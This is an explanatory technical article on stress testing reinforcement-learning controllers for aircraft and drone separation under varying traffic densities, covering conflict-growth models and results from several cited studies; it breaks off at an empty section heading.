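# Stress testing learned safety-critical controllers across traffic loads and operating conditions

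## What is being tested, and what a stress test has to decide

A learned controller is a system that follows a rule produced by training, usually in simulation, instead of one written by an engineer. Researchers have trained such controllers to drive cars, steer drones and keep aircraft apart. A stress test puts the controller in conditions that are harder than usual, or just different, to find out where it stops being safe.

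Load, meaning how much the controller has to handle at once, is the most important condition here. It can be measured as demand or density. Demand is the rate at which vehicles enter the system, and the tester sets it. Density is the number of vehicles present at one time, in a sector or per unit of area. It depends partly on the controller, because a controller that slows vehicles down keeps them in the sector longer. A controller that is safe at one load can be unsafe at a heavier or lighter one.

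Air traffic control is the main example, since its experiments vary density most directly. Human controllers do this work today. Each watches a block of airspace, a sector, and instructs pilots so that no two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum, the smallest distance that the rules permit. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, give the minimum in British basic training as 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.)

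### A policy with three actions

A controller that can only change aircraft speeds is about the simplest kind of learned controller for this job. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, trained one for aircraft that fly along fixed routes and meet where the routes cross or merge. Several later studies also controlled only speed. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, designed a recent version for air taxis and similar craft that can hover.

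In their simulation, each aircraft selects one of three advisories every second: reduce speed by 5 knots, hold it, or increase it by 5 knots. The policy is the trained rule that maps the inputs to an advisory. The inputs are the aircraft's own airspeed, the difference between that and its preferred speed, and, for each other aircraft, the distance left before the two are too close, the bearing, and the relative velocity, split into a part along the line between them and a part across it.

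Reinforcement learning produces the policy. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which the program reads the state of a simulated world, takes an action, and gets back a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. A discount factor applied at each step makes later rewards count for less.

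The reward function encodes the designer's idea of safety. In Aziz and Wei's scheme, an aircraft receives a larger reward the closer it is to its desired speed, unless its projected path leads to a breach of the separation minimum. In that case, a penalty replaces the reward and grows as the breach gets nearer. An aircraft inside the minimum receives a further penalty, which grows as the distance shrinks. A near mid-air collision incurs a 100-point penalty and removes the aircraft from the simulation. The discount factor is 0.99 a second, so a penalty five minutes away is discounted to about 5% of its full value. This is presumably one reason the scheme also penalises predicted breaches, because the collision penalty alone would come too late for the controller to learn much from it.

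The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, alternates between running the current policy in simulated traffic and updating it from the recorded results. A second estimate, called the critic, predicts how much reward to expect from each situation. Each update makes actions more probable if they did better than predicted and less probable if they did worse, with a cap that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. Aziz and Wei made 200 updates, using about 75 days of simulated traffic.

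The policy's behaviour at a given traffic density depends on the training episodes (simulated runs from start to end) that happened to contain such traffic, and on how well the network generalises from the rest. No one specifies in this procedure what to do with four aircraft, or with fifteen. Aziz and Wei warn that a policy optimised for moderate traffic may become unsafe when traffic is dense, or too cautious when it is light, so they drew the number of aircraft in each training episode at random, between 1 and 20.

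### Two aircraft on crossing routes

Picture two aircraft at the same height, each flying at 120 knots. One is 12 nautical miles west of a crossing point and flies east towards it. The other is 10 nautical miles south of the point and flies north. Write p for the position of the northbound aircraft relative to the eastbound one, and v for its relative velocity. If both hold their course and speed, the time to closest approach is

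t = −(p · v) / (v · v)

where the dot means: multiply the matching components and add the results. (A negative t means that the two are already moving apart.) With east and north as the positive directions, p = (12, −10) and v = (−120, 120). Then p · v = −2,640 and v · v = 28,800, so t is 0.092 hours, or five and a half minutes. At that moment the relative position is p + tv = (1, 1), which puts the aircraft 1.4 nautical miles apart.

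That is well inside a minimum of 5 miles, and the pair will come within 5 miles of each other after about 3.8 minutes. A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum within a set look-ahead time, so these two are already in conflict if the look-ahead is five minutes, but not yet if it is three. If nobody acts, the breach will occur, which is called a loss of separation (or "intrusion" in some papers). A near mid-air collision is an approach closer than a much smaller distance, 500 feet in Aziz and Wei. Our pair would lose separation but stay well beyond that distance.

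Speed alone can solve this. If the eastbound aircraft drops to 70 knots at once, the two pass 5.3 miles apart. At 75 knots they pass 4.9 miles apart, which is not enough, so the policy needs ten "reduce" advisories in a row. But a third aircraft, 6 miles behind the slowed one on the same route and still doing 120 knots, would close to 5 miles in a little over a minute. This is a secondary conflict, one caused by resolving another, and such conflicts are a large part of why crowding changes the problem.

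Studies use different distance thresholds, so a count of near mid-air collisions means little without the distance used to define them. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, report that Brittain and Wei required 3 nautical miles of separation; Aziz and Wei use 5. For small drones, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses the same three actions and sets the near mid-air collision threshold at 100 metres (500 feet is about 152 metres). Its separation standard is also 100 metres, so every loss of separation is also a near mid-air collision.

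### The simulator under much of this work

Aziz and Wei trained their controllers in BlueSky, as did Brittain and Wei. BlueSky is an open-source air traffic simulator from the Delft University of Technology that can run faster than real time. Until recently, each research group built its own scenarios in BlueSky or another simulator, with different traffic densities and aircraft models, and often without public code. Groot, Leto and colleagues argue in *BlueSky-Gym* that this makes results hard to compare, and they offer a common set of seven ready-made tasks. Two are teaching examples. The other five are avoiding traffic by climbing or descending, avoiding traffic by turning, leaving a crowded sector, steering around fixed obstacles, and merging into a stream of aircraft bound for a runway. Each episode starts from conditions drawn at random within set bounds, so a network cannot succeed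 by memorising one sequence of moves.

BlueSky-Gym is limited for load testing because the learned policy controls only one aircraft and all the others follow fixed logic. Adding traffic there only adds moving obstacles. In Aziz and Wei's set-up, every aircraft follows the learned policy, so adding traffic also adds decisions that interfere with each other. A failure rate measured in one set-up therefore does not apply to the other.

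Groot and colleagues also ran four standard training algorithms on all seven tasks, with default settings, for two million steps each. On the merging task, two of the four made no progress. It is therefore worth checking that a policy learned its task at the load it trained on before attributing a failure to load.

### Three tests and the decisions they support

"Stress test" can mean at least three things, and people often run one and report it as another.

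A load sweep repeats the same evaluation at several fixed load levels, to show how the failure rate changes with load. It supports a decision about limits: the traffic level at which to cap the controller's use, or the level at which it needs more training. Aziz and Wei's results come close to one. They compared their new network (in its single-layer version) with an earlier design, and sorted the episodes by the largest number of aircraft in the sector at once. These are the figures for the two-route airspace on which they trained:

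| Most aircraft at once | Near mid-air collisions per episode, earlier design | Near mid-air collisions per episode, new network | Time within 10 knots of desired speed, new network | Time in loss of separation, summed over pairs, new network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or fewer | 0.008 | 0.000 | 84% | 119 s |
| 6 to 10 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 71% | 1,120 s |
| 11 or more | 0.337 | 0.000 | 49% | 4,060 s |

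The earlier design's rate of near mid-air collisions rises about fortyfold from the top row to the bottom. Its average over all these episodes is 0.081, less than a quarter of its rate in the heaviest traffic, and a different mix of episodes would change that average. The new network almost never has a near mid-air collision at any traffic level, but in heavy traffic it is slower and spends far more time in loss of separation.

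Aziz and Wei drew the traffic at random, though, and sorted it afterwards by a density that the policy had influenced. This is not quite a load sweep, which would fix the traffic levels first. The training episodes came from the same random draw, so the table doesn't show how the policy performs in traffic beyond what it trained for.

In a search for failures, by contrast, the tester wants to know whether and how the controller can be made to fail, and so steers the simulation towards failure. The best-known method is adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. The results are used to decide what to repair, or which hazard to guard against by other means. One failure is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but because the search is steered towards failures, the number it finds does not estimate how often they would happen in service.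 A search that finds no failures may have missed them because the search was poor.

An acceptance test is for the person who has to decide whether a controller is good enough to use within stated limits. Those limits (this airspace, this weather, at most so many aircraft) are its operating domain. The pass rule has to be set before there are any results. There is already a worked example from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted NATS's basic course for trainee air traffic controllers for use with machines.

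Developers can practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises are hidden from them. In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations. An instructor watches each one and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, giving written reasons. A certified assessor then reviews the reports together, and the agent must be satisfactory in all four areas to pass. When grading safety, instructors consider the distances between aircraft and also whether the agent works in a way that would keep them apart even if it gave no further instructions. A policy that changed its instructions every second could therefore fail on safety even if it avoided every loss of separation.

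The agents failed their first exam, in January 2025, partly because of computing time. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to make one agent plan less far ahead so that it could keep up in real time, which hurt its long-term planning. Slow computation is an obvious thing to watch as traffic grows. By the second round, in August, the agent that works from hand-written rules had improved from unsatisfactory on all four counts to satisfactory on three, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), but that was still not a pass.

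An exam of this kind supports a judgement about competence in traffic like that of the exercises. Three half-hour exercises will not show how far traffic load can rise or fall before that competence is lost.

### How far learned controllers have come in air traffic control

In January 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote that no system in live use anywhere automates an air traffic controller's decisions. The most advanced tools in British control rooms, iFACTS and iTEC, predict flight paths and let a controller try out an instruction before giving it. Carvell and colleagues note in their paper on action-stacking that these tools do not suggest instructions.

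Bluebird is among the more ambitious attempts to go further, but most of its public results don't involve learned policies. The two agents in the 2025 exams used hand-written rules and numerical optimisation. The reinforcement-learning agents in the action-stacking paper handled one or two aircraft at a time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), which comes from within the project, argues that there is a significant gap between the performance of learned policies in simplified simulations and the safety assurance that operations would require, and proposes a rules-based agent instead.

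The project's next large step is a shadow trial. An agent would receive live data about real flights over a one-way link and give instructions only to their digital copies, so that researchers could compare its choices with those of the human controllers on duty. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that the trial was planned for 2026. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, by Keane, Pepper and colleagues, still listed the trial as an aim and the live data feed as work in progress. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, from March 2026, calls Bluebird a research collaboration and gives no date for a trial. NATS has put the simulator to one practical use, recruiting trainee controllers.

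Elsewhere, AI has entered live operations to advise on tasks other than keeping aircraft apart. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration began limited use of a tool named SMART around Washington. SMART forecasts demand and weather and proposes routes and schedules, while controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that staff are supposed to review every suggestion before acting on it. In KUNR radio's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that makes SMART says, "This is not about automating air traffic control."

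In a live trial over the North Atlantic, AI models will recommend small altitude changes to keep aircraft from leaving warming contrails, and controllers will pass the recommendations on to pilots. The UK's Aerospace Technology Institute says the tests will run in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. NATS told International Airport Review that the trial will take place in periods of lower traffic, which is a sensible precaution but means the trial will yield little evidence about heavy traffic.

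## Why sparse and dense traffic are different problems

N aircraft form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could come too close. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, for example, and twenty form 190. Most pairs never come too close, and researchers estimate how many will with a calculation from physics that predicts how often gas molecules collide.

### How conflicts grow with density

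Suppose that aircraft fly in random directions in a flat plane. Seen from one of them, each of the others moves in a straight line at the relative speed of the pair, and a breach will follow if that line passes within the separation minimum, S, on either side. Over any period, then, the aircraft sweeps a strip of airspace 2S wide and as long as the relative distance flown, and it has a conflict with whatever is in the strip. If ρ is the density (aircraft per unit of area) and v is the mean relative speed,

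conflicts per aircraft per unit of time = 2 × S × ρ × v

Each conflict involves two aircraft, so multiplying by N and halving gives N × S × ρ × v for the whole airspace. Since ρ is N divided by the area, the total grows with the square of N.

The mean relative speed is easy to find if everyone flies at the same speed V and all headings are equally likely. Two aircraft whose headings differ by an angle a have a relative speed of 2V sin(a/2), and the average of that over all angles is 4V/π, or about 1.27V. At 400 knots this comes to 509 knots. Now put ten aircraft at the same height in a square 100 nautical miles on a side, with a 5-mile minimum. Each would have about 5 conflicts an hour, which makes about 25 in all. With twenty aircraft, each would have about 10, and the total would be about 100. (Strictly it is slightly less, since an aircraft can't conflict with itself.)

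*Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) tested a three-dimensional version of this model against almost three million simulated flights in BlueSky. Where aircraft could choose any route and height, the number of conflicts grew with the square of the number of aircraft, and the model's predictions were within about 3% of the simulated counts. The simulated aircraft took no avoiding action, so the square law describes traffic before any controller intervenes.

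The model assumes that all aircraft fly at the same speed and that their headings, heights and positions are evenly spread. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018) relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Mixed speeds made almost no difference as long as the average speed stayed the same. When most aircraft flew in similar directions, conflicts fell by a fifth to a quarter, because aircraft going the same way approach each other slowly. Bunching aircraft at similar heights increased conflicts, and in the worst case doubled the computed probability of a conflict.

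Airspace designers reduce conflicts by giving each altitude its own range of headings. Sunil and colleagues found that narrowing this range from 360 to 45 degrees removed 79% of the conflicts between cruising aircraft. It did not reduce conflicts involving climbing or descending aircraft, which made up 78% of the remaining conflicts. Layering lowered the total, but the number of conflicts of each type still grew with the square of the traffic.

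When aircraft fly fixed routes, the safer route layout can depend on the amount of traffic, so comparing layouts at a single traffic level could lead to the wrong choice. Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, calculated upper bounds on the risk of a loss of separation in a hexagon of airspace with 15-mile sides. They compared a layout with three entry and three exit points to one with seven of each. The three-entry layout is safer in light traffic because fewer routes cross. In heavy traffic its few routes fill up, aircraft come too close to others on the same route, and the seven-entry layout becomes safer.

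### More than one intruder at a time

A pilot or controller with one conflict to solve has a fairly simple job, but when there are two at once, solving one may make the other worse. The gas model shows how quickly simultaneous conflicts become the usual case as traffic gets denser.

Multiply the conflict rate per aircraft by the look-ahead time, and the result, m, is the average number of other aircraft with which an aircraft is in conflict at any moment. Call these its intruders. If the aircraft are scattered independently, the number of intruders follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of independent chance events. The probability of having none is e^(−m), and the probability of having exactly one is m × e^(−m). Of all the situations with at least one intruder, the share with two or more is therefore

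(1 − e^(−m) − m × e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m))

The share of conflict situations with more than one intruder is 2.5% when m is 0.05, 23% when m is 0.5 and 42% when m is 1. In the 100-mile square, with a five-minute look-ahead, m is 0.05 with about one other aircraft present and 1 with about 24. A thousand conflict situations at the lower density would include only about 25 with more than one intruder, which is a small sample for judging a controller.

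In light traffic, doubling the density doubles the number of conflicts per aircraft, quadruples the total number of conflicts, and multiplies the number of situations with several intruders by about eight. A tester who counts only conflicts will miss much of the increase in situations with several intruders.

Real traffic bunches where routes cross or merge, so two traffic samples with the same number of conflicts can differ a lot in difficulty. *Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (2024) describes a test-case generator that lets the user set the total number of conflicts, as a share of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs among N aircraft, and separately cap the number that any one aircraft may have. For example, 20 aircraft with conflicts in 10% of pairs have 19 conflicts. In the published trials, the cap for such a case ranged from 5 to 9 conflicts per aircraft.

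### Chains, and traffic that nobody can keep apart

The crossing example from the previous section shows how an aircraft can run out of options. If only the eastbound aircraft changes speed, it has to slow from 120 knots to 73 or less to pass safely behind the northbound one, or fly faster than 310 knots to pass in front, so a single intruder rules out every speed in between.

The third aircraft, which follows 6 miles behind, rules out the slow speeds as well, so the leader has no safe speed left.

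The follower could slow down too, but the leader, at 70 knots, has to fall 5.3 miles behind its original schedule before it can speed up again, and a 6-mile gap has only one mile to spare. So the follower has to fall back 4.3 miles, the aircraft behind it 3.3 miles, and so on, until five aircraft behind the leader have slowed. With 8-mile gaps, only one would have to. Doubling the density of the queue, by shrinking the gaps from 11 miles to 5.5, raises the number that have to slow from zero to ten. Each of these speed changes can also start a new conflict at another crossing.

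How a controller resolves conflicts affects how many of these secondary conflicts it creates. In *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) simulated drones that climb or descend through layers of cruising drones. They compared learned policies with a hand-written geometric rule, which resolves each conflict with the smallest possible change in velocity. The learned policies produced more secondary conflicts, even at densities where the two methods had similar rates of loss of separation. A small change takes a drone through less new airspace, but the reward function did not favor small changes.

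Whether a safe action exists depends partly on which actions the controller has. If the controller in the crossing example could turn the leader or make it climb, the leader might still have a safe action. Other limits apply to every controller. A route on which aircraft fly at 458 knots and at least 5 miles apart can carry 92 aircraft an hour. If two streams of 50 an hour merge onto it, no controller, human or learned, can accommodate them all, and someone has to hold traffic back before the merge. Failures in tests beyond that limit are little evidence of how well the policy works.

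### When avoiding traffic creates more of it

*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019), an early study of learned collision avoidance in crowded airspace, starts from a method that works well for pairs of drones. The method uses a precomputed table for encounters between two drones at the same height. For every combination of positions, headings and speeds, the table gives a value to each of six advisories: carry on freely, hold the current heading, or turn left or right, gently or sharply. When there are several intruders, the method looks up each one separately instead of considering them together. It then scores each advisory by its worst value across the intruders and picks the advisory with the best score.

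Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to correct the table. The corrected value of an advisory is

(1 − w) × table value + w × network's correction

where w sets how much the correction counts. The network takes in up to four intruders at once, along with the direction and distance of the drone's destination. Its reward function penalises close approaches, but also turning and flying away from the destination.

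In the main test, drones flew from random points in a 10 by 10 kilometre area to random destinations. Demand is the take-off rate, and a near mid-air collision here means an approach within 150 metres.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | Collisions, no avoidance | Collisions, table only | Collisions, nearest intruder only | Collisions, table with correction | Route length, table only | Route length, table with correction |
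| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 5.1 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 7.69 | 1.62 |

"Collisions" are near mid-air collisions per flight hour, and route length is a multiple of the direct distance. The paper labels the collision figures as thousandths, probably by mistake. Without avoidance, the gas formula predicts about 10 near mid-air collisions per flight hour at the lowest take-off rate and 120 at the highest, regardless of the drones' speed. The printed numbers are close to these predictions when read without the factor of a thousand. The comparisons between methods hold with or without that factor.

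At the highest take-off rate, the table-only method did worse than no avoidance at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to its winding routes, which took the drones into more encounters. The route lengths support this explanation. The drones flew 7.7 times as far, so they stayed in the air about 7.7 times as long, and at the same demand the airspace held about that many times more drones. Multiplying the no-avoidance collision rate by 7.7 gives about 660, compared with the method's actual rate of 92. By this rough estimate, the method still prevented six out of seven collisions in the much denser traffic that its routes created.

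The results for 40 take-offs would have been a useful warning. The table-only method still looked fairly safe, at 8.2 collisions, but routes had already grown to three times the direct distance. The learned correction delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it, since its collision rate more than tripled between 40 and 60 take-offs.

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of what they call decision burden, the number of intruders a system has to deal with per encounter. They grouped encounters by number of intruders and called an airspace dense when the share of encounters with several intruders passed a chosen threshold. At the lowest take-off rate, more than half of the encounters involved only one intruder. To measure how much an avoidance method changes the traffic, they compared the share of encounters in each group with and without the method, added up the absolute differences and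 halved the sum. The result is 0 if the shares don't change and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. At the highest take-off rate it was 0.41 for the table-only method, 0.28 for the corrected method and 0.07 for a method that avoided only the nearest intruder. That last method had more collisions than the corrected one, so disturbing the traffic as little as possible is not a good goal on its own.

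The paper's suggestions for future work included training a policy from scratch, perhaps with proximal policy optimisation, instead of correcting a table. Later controllers have been trained from scratch, Aziz and Wei's with that algorithm and Groot and colleagues' with a different one. The other big change is how the network takes in the surrounding traffic.

### How many aircraft the network can take in

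A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs. Groot and colleagues gave theirs room for three intruders, and Li and colleagues gave theirs room for four. If the number of aircraft nearby follows a Poisson distribution, this is how often there are too many to fit:

| Average number nearby | More than three nearby | More than four nearby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 35% | 18% |
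| 5 | 73% | 56% |

A fourth place helps, but only until traffic gets a bit heavier.

The effect of leaving aircraft out of a policy's input depends on which ones are left out. Groot and colleagues considered the drones within 556 metres that lay between the controlled drone's current height and its target height. They ranked drones already in a loss of separation first, then those in conflict, then those that would reach their closest point soonest, and kept the top three. If traffic was spread evenly over the layers, a drone starting its climb would have about three candidates on average at the lightest density they tested and about 37 at the heaviest. Three well-chosen intruders may be enough to avoid the next loss of separation, but they are a poor basis for finding a gap that will stay open.

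When there are fewer aircraft than places, the usual solution is to pad the empty places with zeros. The network then has to learn that a row of zeros means no aircraft, not an aircraft at distance zero. Li and colleagues tried filling their four places with either the four nearest intruders or the nearest intruder in each quarter of the surrounding circle. They noted that the first method leaves fewer places empty, which could help training. It also had the lower collision rate at every take-off rate.

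Attention avoids the fixed limit. The network turns each intruder into a list of numbers and gives it a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then takes the weighted average of the lists. That average has the same length for two intruders as for fifty, so the network doesn't have to drop intruders or pad its input. A transformer, which Aziz and Wei used, repeats this in layers and can also let the aircraft's lists influence each other, so the network can represent how two intruders relate to each other.

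A network that accepts any number of aircraft may still handle some numbers badly. Because the weights on the aircraft add up to one, many harmless aircraft can reduce the weight on a dangerous one. If a dangerous intruder scores 3 points more than each harmless aircraft, on the usual exponential scale, it gets 83% of the weight among five aircraft, 51% among twenty and 29% among fifty. A plain average also gives the same result for two identical threats as for one. Training can teach a network to get around both problems, but only for the numbers of aircraft that occur in training. Aziz and Wei's network would accept more than 20 aircraft, but no training episode had that many.

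### What makes light traffic hard

Sparse traffic is mostly easy for a geometric rule, but it is a problem for a learned policy because the policy learns from failures and near-failures, which hardly ever happen in light traffic.

Groot and colleagues set the reward to zero at every step without a loss of separation. After training, their policy for the lightest traffic lost separation about once in 200 climbs or descents, each of which includes many uneventful steps. Their algorithm stores past steps and draws 256 of them for each update. If one stored step in 10,000 involved a loss of separation, only 2.5% of updates would include such a step, compared with 92% if one in 100 did. Losses of separation also become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves it fewer failures to learn from. Aziz and Wei also penalise predicted breaches, which are much more common than actual breaches and so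 give the policy more to learn from.

Groot and colleagues describe this as a problem of imbalanced data. They tried training at higher densities, which mostly worked, though the benefit was less clear in the lightest traffic. A policy trained in dense traffic gets little practice with inputs that are normal in sparse traffic. If a network has four input slots for intruders and is trained with an average of ten aircraft nearby, at least one slot will be empty about 1% of the time. In traffic with an average of one aircraft nearby, that rises to 98%.

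Mixing traffic densities in training provides less experience of sparse traffic than the number of sparse episodes suggests, because crowded episodes contain more aircraft and each one adds experience. Aziz and Wei drew between 1 and 20 aircraft at random for each episode, so about a quarter of the episodes had five or fewer. If every aircraft flies for about the same time, those episodes supply only 7% of the flying time and 1.5% of the pairs of aircraft.

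A policy can also learn behavior that works only in light traffic. Groot and colleagues found that the policy they trained in their lightest traffic took longer to climb or descend when they put it in heavier traffic. They think it had learned to loiter, which is safe when the layers are nearly empty. In heavy traffic it had nowhere safe to wait, and it lost separation more often.

Vehicles also tend to move faster in sparse traffic, as Aziz and Wei's aircraft did, and this might make their failures more severe. A car at 100 km/h carries four times the kinetic energy of the same car at 50 km/h. Speed matters less in the air, where a collision at any cruising speed is likely to be fatal. The two drone studies measure severity by how close the aircraft came, so they don't account for speed. Li and colleagues found no strong link between severity and the number of aircraft in an encounter. Groot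 and colleagues found that severity rose slightly with density, both for the geometric rule and for policies tested at the density they had trained on.

The one exception was a policy trained in extremely dense traffic, which had more severe losses of separation at the two lightest densities than in heavier traffic. The cruising drones flew at 10 metres a second throughout, so their speed can't explain the difference. Unfamiliar inputs are a more likely cause, though Groot and colleagues leave the question open.

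## What happens when a controller meets a density it was not trained on

A learned controller may fail more often in heavier traffic because such traffic is harder for any controller, because its training did not include similar traffic, or both. More training might fix the second problem, but traffic that is simply too hard calls for a limit on density.

A cross-test can help separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from the effect of harder traffic. The tester trains several policies, each at a different density, and runs all of them at every test density. If a policy trained at another density does worse than the policy trained at the test density, the gap is due to unfamiliarity. This takes a lot of computing, and someone who has bought a finished controller can't do it. A check that takes less computing is to run a geometric rule at the same loads. The rule has no training density,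 so its failure rate gives a rough idea of how much harder the traffic has become.

### The first tests, 2019 to 2021

Brittain and Wei made one of the early claims that a learned controller can cope with dense traffic. Their 2019 paper reports that the controller resolved 99.97% of conflicts at intersections in traffic of "extreme" density, but both the percentage and the description of the density are somewhat misleading.

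The percentage is the share of aircraft that left the sector without a loss of separation. In each of 200 test runs, 30 aircraft entered the sector, and on average 29.99 left it without a loss of separation. The standard deviation was 0.141, which would result if two aircraft lost separation in one run and none did in the other 199. This is a very good result, but some of the 6,000 aircraft would have crossed safely without a controller, so the share of conflicts resolved was probably a little lower.

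Aircraft entered at intervals of 4 to 6 minutes. Even if that applies to each route separately, each route received only about 12 aircraft an hour, while it could carry about 150 at 458 knots with the paper's 3-mile minimum separation. Brittain and Wei also tested at the same demand they trained on, so their result doesn't show how the controller would perform at other levels.

In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) did change the demand after training. Their controller also adjusts only speed, but its network uses attention, so it takes every aircraft in the sector as input. They trained it on a simple route layout, with aircraft 3 to 6 minutes apart. They then ran it without further training on three more complicated layouts (B, C and D) at the same intervals, at longer ones (6 to 10 minutes) and at shorter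 ones (2.6 to 3 minutes).

The paper's score is the average number of aircraft, over 50 runs, that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another. A score such as 22.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how many aircraft entered. The best score was 30.00 and the 2019 experiment used 30 aircraft, so the table below assumes 30 per run and converts the scores into the share of aircraft that lost separation. The "voting" columns refer to a safety module described below.

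| Minutes between aircraft | Layout B | Layout C | Layout D | B, with voting | C, with voting | D, with voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 10 | 9% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 0% | 11% |
| 3 to 6 (as in training) | 18% | 14% | 22% | 8% | 1% | 17% |
| 2.6 to 3 | 25% | 37% | 30% | 12% | 3% | 19% |

The policy alone did worse in heavier traffic on every layout. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and test density, but the experiment can't show that because it doesn't include a policy trained at the short intervals. As a rough check, the gas model from the previous section predicts that if the policy resolved conflicts equally well in all traffic, the share of aircraft that lose separation would rise by about the same factor as demand. From the top row to the bottom, the average interval falls from 8 minutes to 2.8, so demand rises by a factor of 2.9.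 The share that lost separation rose by a factor of 2.8 on layout B and 2.4 on layout D, so heavier traffic could account for all of the increase on those layouts. On layout C it rose by a factor of 5.6, which suggests that the policy resolved conflicts less well in heavier traffic.

Results with the voting module support that reading of layout C. The module makes five copies of the aircraft's inputs and adds a little random noise to each. For each copy, it runs the network five times, each time switching off a random fifth of the units in two of its layers, and draws an action from the results. The action with the most votes wins. Without any new training, the module cut the share of aircraft that lost separation on layout C in the heaviest traffic from 37% to 3%. So the traffic was manageable, even with speed changes alone, and most of the failures came from fragile decisions by the policy.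 The module helped much less on layout D, and the experiment doesn't show whether the traffic there was harder to manage or the policy's mistakes were harder to correct by voting.

The new layouts probably worsened performance considerably by themselves, since 14% to 22% of aircraft lost separation even at the intervals used in training. A tester who changes the route layout and the traffic level together should also run the original layout at the new traffic levels, to see how the policy responds when only the traffic changes.

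### The Delft experiment

The 2024 drone paper by Groot and colleagues, cited in the previous section, includes a real cross-test. The drones fly in 16 layers, each 50 feet thick. Each layer allows a 45-degree range of headings, so eight layers cover all directions. Short trips use the lower eight layers and long trips use the upper eight. A drone that enters the measured area has a 5% chance of being sent to the other half, which means crossing about eight layers of traffic.

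Cruising drones fly straight and never give way. A drone that is climbing or descending must stay at least 50 metres from every drone in the layer it is passing through. It can turn, change speed and pause its climb or descent, but it can't reverse it. Its only penalty is 0.25 per time step for each drone closer than 50 metres. It gets no reward for arriving early or flying smoothly.

Groot and colleagues compared three methods at six traffic densities, from 25 to 300 drones per square nautical mile. This is 206 to 2,473 drones in the simulated disc, which has a radius of 3 kilometres. In the first method, which has no avoidance, a drone flies straight to its new layer. The second, a geometric rule, starts on the same path and leaves it only to resolve a conflict, then holds the new course until the two drones have passed. The original rule runs on both aircraft in a conflict, but here only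 the climbing or descending drone used it. The third, a learned policy, acts at every step, even when there is no conflict, so it can move to a better position in advance.

In the first experiment, each learned policy flew at the density it was trained on, so the table covers six policies. The figures are losses of separation per 1,000 altitude changes.

| Drones per square nautical mile | Geometric rule | Learned policy | Learned policy relative to rule |
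| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | 88% more |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | 86% more |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | 17% fewer |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 2% fewer |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | 12% more |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | 30% fewer |

Both methods prevent most of the losses that would otherwise occur. At the lightest density, a drone that enters a layer at a random point has a 0.36% chance of being within 50 metres of another. Over eight layers, that alone would cause about 28 losses per 1,000 manoeuvres, roughly six times the rate under the learned policy and eleven times the rate under the rule.

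Density rises twelvefold from the top row to the bottom. The rule's failure rate rises thirteenfold, about what we would expect if it resolved the same share of conflicts at every density. The learned policies' failure rate rises only fivefold. Groot and colleagues conclude that the learned policies handle rising density better than the rule does, which is a fair summary of the top and bottom rows.

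The results at the middle densities are less regular. The learned policy's advantage appears at 100, almost vanishes at 150, becomes a disadvantage at 200 and returns at 300. (The later section on how many runs a test needs discusses whether gaps of this size are statistically secure.) Nothing about the traffic suggests why 200 should be different. But each row has its own policy, and training involves a good deal of chance, so one poor training run would be enough to produce the dip. Testing a single policy at all six densities would have given smoother results, because luck in training would then affect every row alike.

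### Policies out of their element

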